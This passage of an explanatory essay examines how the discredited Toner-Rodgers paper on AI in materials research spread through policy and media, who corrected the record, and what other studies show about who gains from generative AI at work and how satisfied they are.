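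The small gap in the last row is in some ways the most telling. Toner-Rodgers reports that the company put 404 scientists in the first wave, but the percentages in the survey table imply about 420, or at least 415 with the most favourable rounding. The same calculation gives too few scientists in the second and third waves. Unlike a scientist's age or output, their assigned wave doesn't change over time, so a different date of measurement can't explain the discrepancy.

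## How the claims entered debates on skills and work, and what other evidence shows

When Toner-Rodgers circulated the paper, several studies of language models at work had already found that AI helped weaker workers most, which narrowed gaps in performance. The best known was *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied thousands of customer support agents at a large software company that gave some agents an AI assistant before others. The assistant, which the company had trained on its best agents' conversations, suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), agents with the assistant and two months of experience handled calls as well as agents with six months of experience and no assistant.

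Studies of other jobs also found that AI helped less experienced or less skilled workers more. In trials of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests computer code, Microsoft's recent hires gained more than its longer-serving developers. The Economist's *How AI will divide the best from the rest* (2025) described two further examples. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT found that ChatGPT improved the work of weaker writers most, and many of them did better by using its text unedited. Jonathan Choi and colleagues found that an AI tool helped the least talented law students most with legal drafting.

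Toner-Rodgers reported the opposite for expert work, and his explanation, the scientists' differing judgment, left the earlier studies intact.

### Why the result appealed to Autor and Acemoglu

The two professors who championed the paper disagreed about AI. Autor hoped it would let more people do work that now takes a highly trained specialist, and so narrow income gaps. Acemoglu worried it would widen those gaps and do little for productivity. As Dugan and Lahart pointed out, the reported results partly conflicted with both views. The paper reported a 44% rise in discoveries, which fit Autor's optimism better than Acemoglu's doubts about productivity. But it also reported that the gains went mostly to the best scientists, which was closer to the inequality Acemoglu feared.

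In a Wall Street Journal article of 30 December, *New Study Shows AI Made Some Workers More Productive*, Lahart (2024) quoted Acemoglu calling the research "fantastic" and Autor saying "I was floored". Neither changed his mind about AI, and even sound data would have given them little reason to. Few people design materials for a living, so a large gain in one laboratory is compatible with a small gain across the economy. AI could also still help less specialised workers in other fields, even if scientists gained unequally.

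Their praise probably helped the paper more than agreement would have, because enthusiasm from two prominent economists with opposing views, neither of whom had predicted the result, looked disinterested. MIT advertised the praise too. In *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, a notice from the university's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences dated 10 January 2025, Daniel (2025) wrote that both professors had "raved" about the research. Elkan had emailed them his doubts five days earlier.

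### How the claims spread

Congress heard about the paper before most newspapers covered it. A witness cited it in testimony in November 2024, according to Dugan and Lahart, and the journal Nature highlighted it within weeks. Best of AI's *Huge randomized trial of AI boosts discovery* (2024), a summary of Nature's news story, included the rest of the headline, "at least for good scientists". The story also covered the scientists' lower satisfaction. In another summary, Slashdot's *AI Boosts Materials Discovery By 44% at Major US Lab* (2024), Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, cautioned that the company's secrecy limited independent verification.

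In February 2025 The Economist accepted that AI had helped novices in simple tasks, but wrote that newer studies of complex work, including Toner-Rodgers' findings on unequal gains, pointed to wider divides. Its three examples were scientific research, running a business and investing.

In a speech on 1 April, *The transformative power of AI*, Christine Lagarde (2025), the president of the European Central Bank, gave the same three examples in the same order as The Economist. Like the magazine, she contrasted "early studies" with newer ones on "more complex tasks", and she added that some less productive workers saw no improvement. She concluded that labour market inequality was likely to increase. Her footnotes cite the three original papers and not the magazine, but the wording is so close that whoever drafted the passage probably worked from the article, which would mean that the magazine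 chose the studies rather than the bank.

The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, used both claims in its report of 27 March 2025. It compared the materials laboratory's results with those for support agents and software developers, and attributed the conflict between them to differences between the tools. But it misreported the satisfaction result, writing that the less productive scientists were less satisfied, when Toner-Rodgers had reported that even the most productive disliked the change in their tasks. Wladawsky-Berger, who blogs about innovation, mistakenly wrote that scientists with the tool spent 74% of their time evaluating candidates. The paper reported a 74% increase, to 40% of their time.

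After MIT had disavowed the paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) used it in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, F&D. They contrasted the 81% gain among top scientists with the gains among customer support agents, whose productivity rose by 14% on average and by 34% among novice and low-skilled agents. They argued that AI helps weaker workers when a job depends on prediction, and stronger workers when it depends on judgment. The three economists had long described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper and judgment more valuable. The paper's fit with their theory is unsurprising, because Agrawal had co-developed the search model that Toner-Rodgers adapted.

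Toner-Rodgers' finding fitted the three economists' article less well than it seemed to, because he used "judgment" differently. In the article, prediction means assigning probabilities to outcomes, and judgment means assigning values to their consequences. A scientist who ranks candidates by their chance of working is therefore making predictions, though Toner-Rodgers called this judgment. In the economists' terms, he had described scientists who could predict what the AI tool could not. This matters because a better tool might take over that kind of skill.

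The magazine published the article online on 2 June 2025, more than two weeks after MIT's statement, and removed the paper from the article on 16 June. The corrected version by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb instead cites a study of a university debating competition by Roldán Monés of Esade Business School, who found that AI made stronger debaters 12% more likely to win and changed little for the others. The argument about judgment stayed the same. That is defensible because the argument came from theory, but it means the 81% had been an illustration rather than the basis for the conclusion.

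### Who corrected the record

| Where the claims appeared | Claims used | After MIT's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | Both | Removed the case study and said why, in a version dated 16 May 2025 |
| Quanta Magazine | Both | Marked the references with asterisks, 19 May 2025 |
| Wladawsky-Berger | Both | Added a postscript |
| Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb | Unequal gains | Replaced the paper with another study, 16 June 2025 |
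| The Economist | Unequal gains | Published a separate follow-up, 22 May 2025 |
| Lagarde | Unequal gains | No correction as of July 2026 |
| Morse, in Fortune | Lower satisfaction | No correction as of May 2026 |

The Atlantic added an editor's note to its interview, and Lahart later co-wrote the Wall Street Journal's investigation. Stanford's web page *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists The Economist's follow-up, *What the failure of a superstar student reveals about economics*. The notice from MIT's own school still had no correction in January 2026.

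The Congressional Research Service handled its correction best, because its readers can see what it removed and why. But it left in a sentence concluding that the case studies "highlight how much is still unknown" about who will be most affected. That no longer made much sense, because both of the remaining studies found that less experienced workers gained most.

The statistician Andrew Gelman asked in May 2025 why so many people had believed the paper. He mocked Freakonomics and NPR for repeating it, but thought it looked like a real economics paper, down to the footnote thanking 21 people. When he read it after the scandal broke, he found errors that could be spotted without knowledge of materials science. In one table, Toner-Rodgers marked an estimate of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105 as significant at the 1% level. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error is 1.86, below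 the usual threshold of about 1.96 for significance at even the 5% level.

Gelman doubted that he would have noticed anything wrong if someone had sent him the paper without warning. He wrote that as a referee he might have pointed out the errors, and Toner-Rodgers could then have fixed them. Gelman treated the study as simply fake, which goes further than MIT's public statement, but his point that careful reading can improve a bad paper without exposing it holds either way. MIT's economists seem to have drawn a similar lesson, as they were discussing whether to examine the raw data behind graduate students' papers, according to Dugan and Lahart.

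### Independent evidence on who gains

In June 2026, Rinehart told a Senate committee that trials and surveys now covered customer support, software, legal analysis, writing, education and firm performance (*The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, 2026). He did not list laboratory research, so the evidence that can replace Toner-Rodgers' paper comes from settings that only partly resemble the laboratory it described.

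The closest parallel to the paper's explanation comes from small businesses in Kenya. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs an AI assistant and, as The Economist reported, stronger performers raised their profits by more than 15% while the profits of weaker ones fell. The weaker entrepreneurs followed generic advice, such as to advertise more. The stronger ones used the assistant to find solutions to their specific problems, such as new sources of power during blackouts. As in the supposed laboratory, the AI offered suggestions of uneven quality and people had to choose among them. But a laboratory tests a candidate before it builds a product, while entrepreneurs who take bad advice lose money directly, which could explain why the weaker ones lost ground instead of merely gaining little.

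Alex Kim and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern among investors. Participants used AI to analyse companies' earnings calls and then allocated $1,000 in a simulated portfolio. With AI, sophisticated investors earned nearly 10% higher returns, while the others earned about 2% more. The study tested only one kind of decision.

These results can be reconciled with the levelling studies. A weak writer could hand in ChatGPT's text unchanged, and a new support agent could repeat a reply modelled on the best agents, but the entrepreneurs had to work out which advice suited their business. AI seems to favour stronger workers when its output needs sorting or adapting. This version of the judgment explanation does not depend on Toner-Rodgers's data.

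A large experiment on scientists complicates this account. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 31,020 preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) to two nearly equal groups. They emailed authors in one group a link to AI-generated feedback on their paper, including a review, alternative titles and a grammar check, and did not contact authors in the other. Over the next month, papers in the first group had 12.55% more revisions than papers in the second.

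The effect was mainly among less established researchers. Revisions rose by 20.2% among authors with a lower h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a scientist has, and by 18.9% among those earlier in their careers. The effects for more established authors were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. If only the ability to sort good suggestions from bad mattered, established scientists should have benefited most from the feedback. Wang and colleagues suggest that established scientists needed it less because they already had colleagues to criticise their drafts.

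Like the experiment described in the paper, this one was randomised and involved working scientists, but its outcome was revision of a paper, which is far from a discovery. Revisions are rare, so the 12.55% amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers. Some authors may have revised because an email reminded them of their paper. An effect that is significant in one group but not in another also does not prove that the groups differ. The result is better evidence that AI feedback reaches people who lack other critics than that it makes weaker scientists more productive.

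A study of more than 41 million research papers covers far more of science than Toner-Rodgers' paper but did not randomly assign scientists to use AI. According to *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, scientists who adopted AI wrote 3.02 times as many papers over their careers as other scientists and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI also became research leaders nearly 1.5 years earlier. Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) reported that research focus narrowed at the same time.

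These figures compare scientists who use AI with those who don't, not strong scientists with weak ones who have the same tool. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may have adopted AI first, and the figures also depend on the field. James Evans, a co-author, said in sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* that scientists who did not use AI were working on a wider set of problems. Some of the threefold difference may therefore reflect who adopted AI and what they studied.

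Practice with AI may create another divide. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) cited usage data from Anthropic as evidence of a gap between experienced users and newcomers. But people who get little from AI are likely to stop using it, so experienced users would look more successful even if they learned nothing from practice.

Whether a tool widens or narrows the gap between people can also depend on how researchers rank them. In *Equalizer or amplifier?*, Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that computers increased inequality across education levels but reduced it across levels of cognitive ability. Toner-Rodgers ranked scientists by past discoveries, while Wang and colleagues used citations and career length.

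Narrowing the performance gap between workers does not necessarily make their pay more equal. The Economist argued that support agents might lose their jobs to the same technology that had helped novices catch up. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but the employment gap it associates with AI had widened to 19% for young workers. AI can make employers less willing to hire beginners even if it helps beginners most once they have a job.

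### Independent evidence on satisfaction

The support agents' experience was almost the reverse of what Toner-Rodgers reported. According to the Congressional Research Service, customers were less likely to shout or swear at agents who had the assistant, or to ask for a manager, and those agents were less likely to leave the company. Unlike the survey in the paper, this evidence comes from what people did while some agents still lacked the tool. It doesn't show whether the agents found their work more interesting.

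The evidence on the assistant also doesn't contradict the claim that scientists were unhappy, because the assistant made an unpleasant part of its users' job easier, while the supposed laboratory tool took over design. The experiment Brookings described, in which people credited AI with the creative part of a task, is closer to the paper's explanation. But its participants were reacting to a single task, not to losing part of a profession they had trained for.

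*AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* reported that, in the study of 41 million papers, junior researchers who used AI were less likely to drop out of academia. This is indirect evidence about job satisfaction, because the result would be surprising if AI had made most of them miserable. But people often leave academia because they can't find a permanent post, and scientists who publish more are better placed to get one, so they may stay whether or not they enjoy the work.

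### Autor and Acemoglu in 2026

Acemoglu still expects AI to raise productivity only a little. In *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June 2026 that Acemoglu put the gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, at roughly 0.55% over the next decade. In a March 2026 speech, the ECB (2026) placed his work at the lower end of a very wide range of forecasts.

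Acemoglu and Autor were among the 16 economists in The Wall Street Journal's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI*, published in June 2026, and others still place them in different camps. A Carnegie Endowment chart of the AI jobs debate lists Autor, with an asterisk, among "the excited" and Acemoglu among "the patient".

Acemoglu now bases his argument about inequality on who uses AI at all. *Three Insights for the Week*, an MIT Sloan newsletter, cites a Financial Times poll in which more than 60% of the best-paid workers used AI daily, compared with 16% of the lowest-paid. Acemoglu told the Financial Times that using the models takes education, quantitative skills and familiarity with computers, and that AI would "almost for sure" increase inequality between labour and capital. The levelling studies don't answer this objection, because they measured what happened after an employer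 or researcher gave people the tool.
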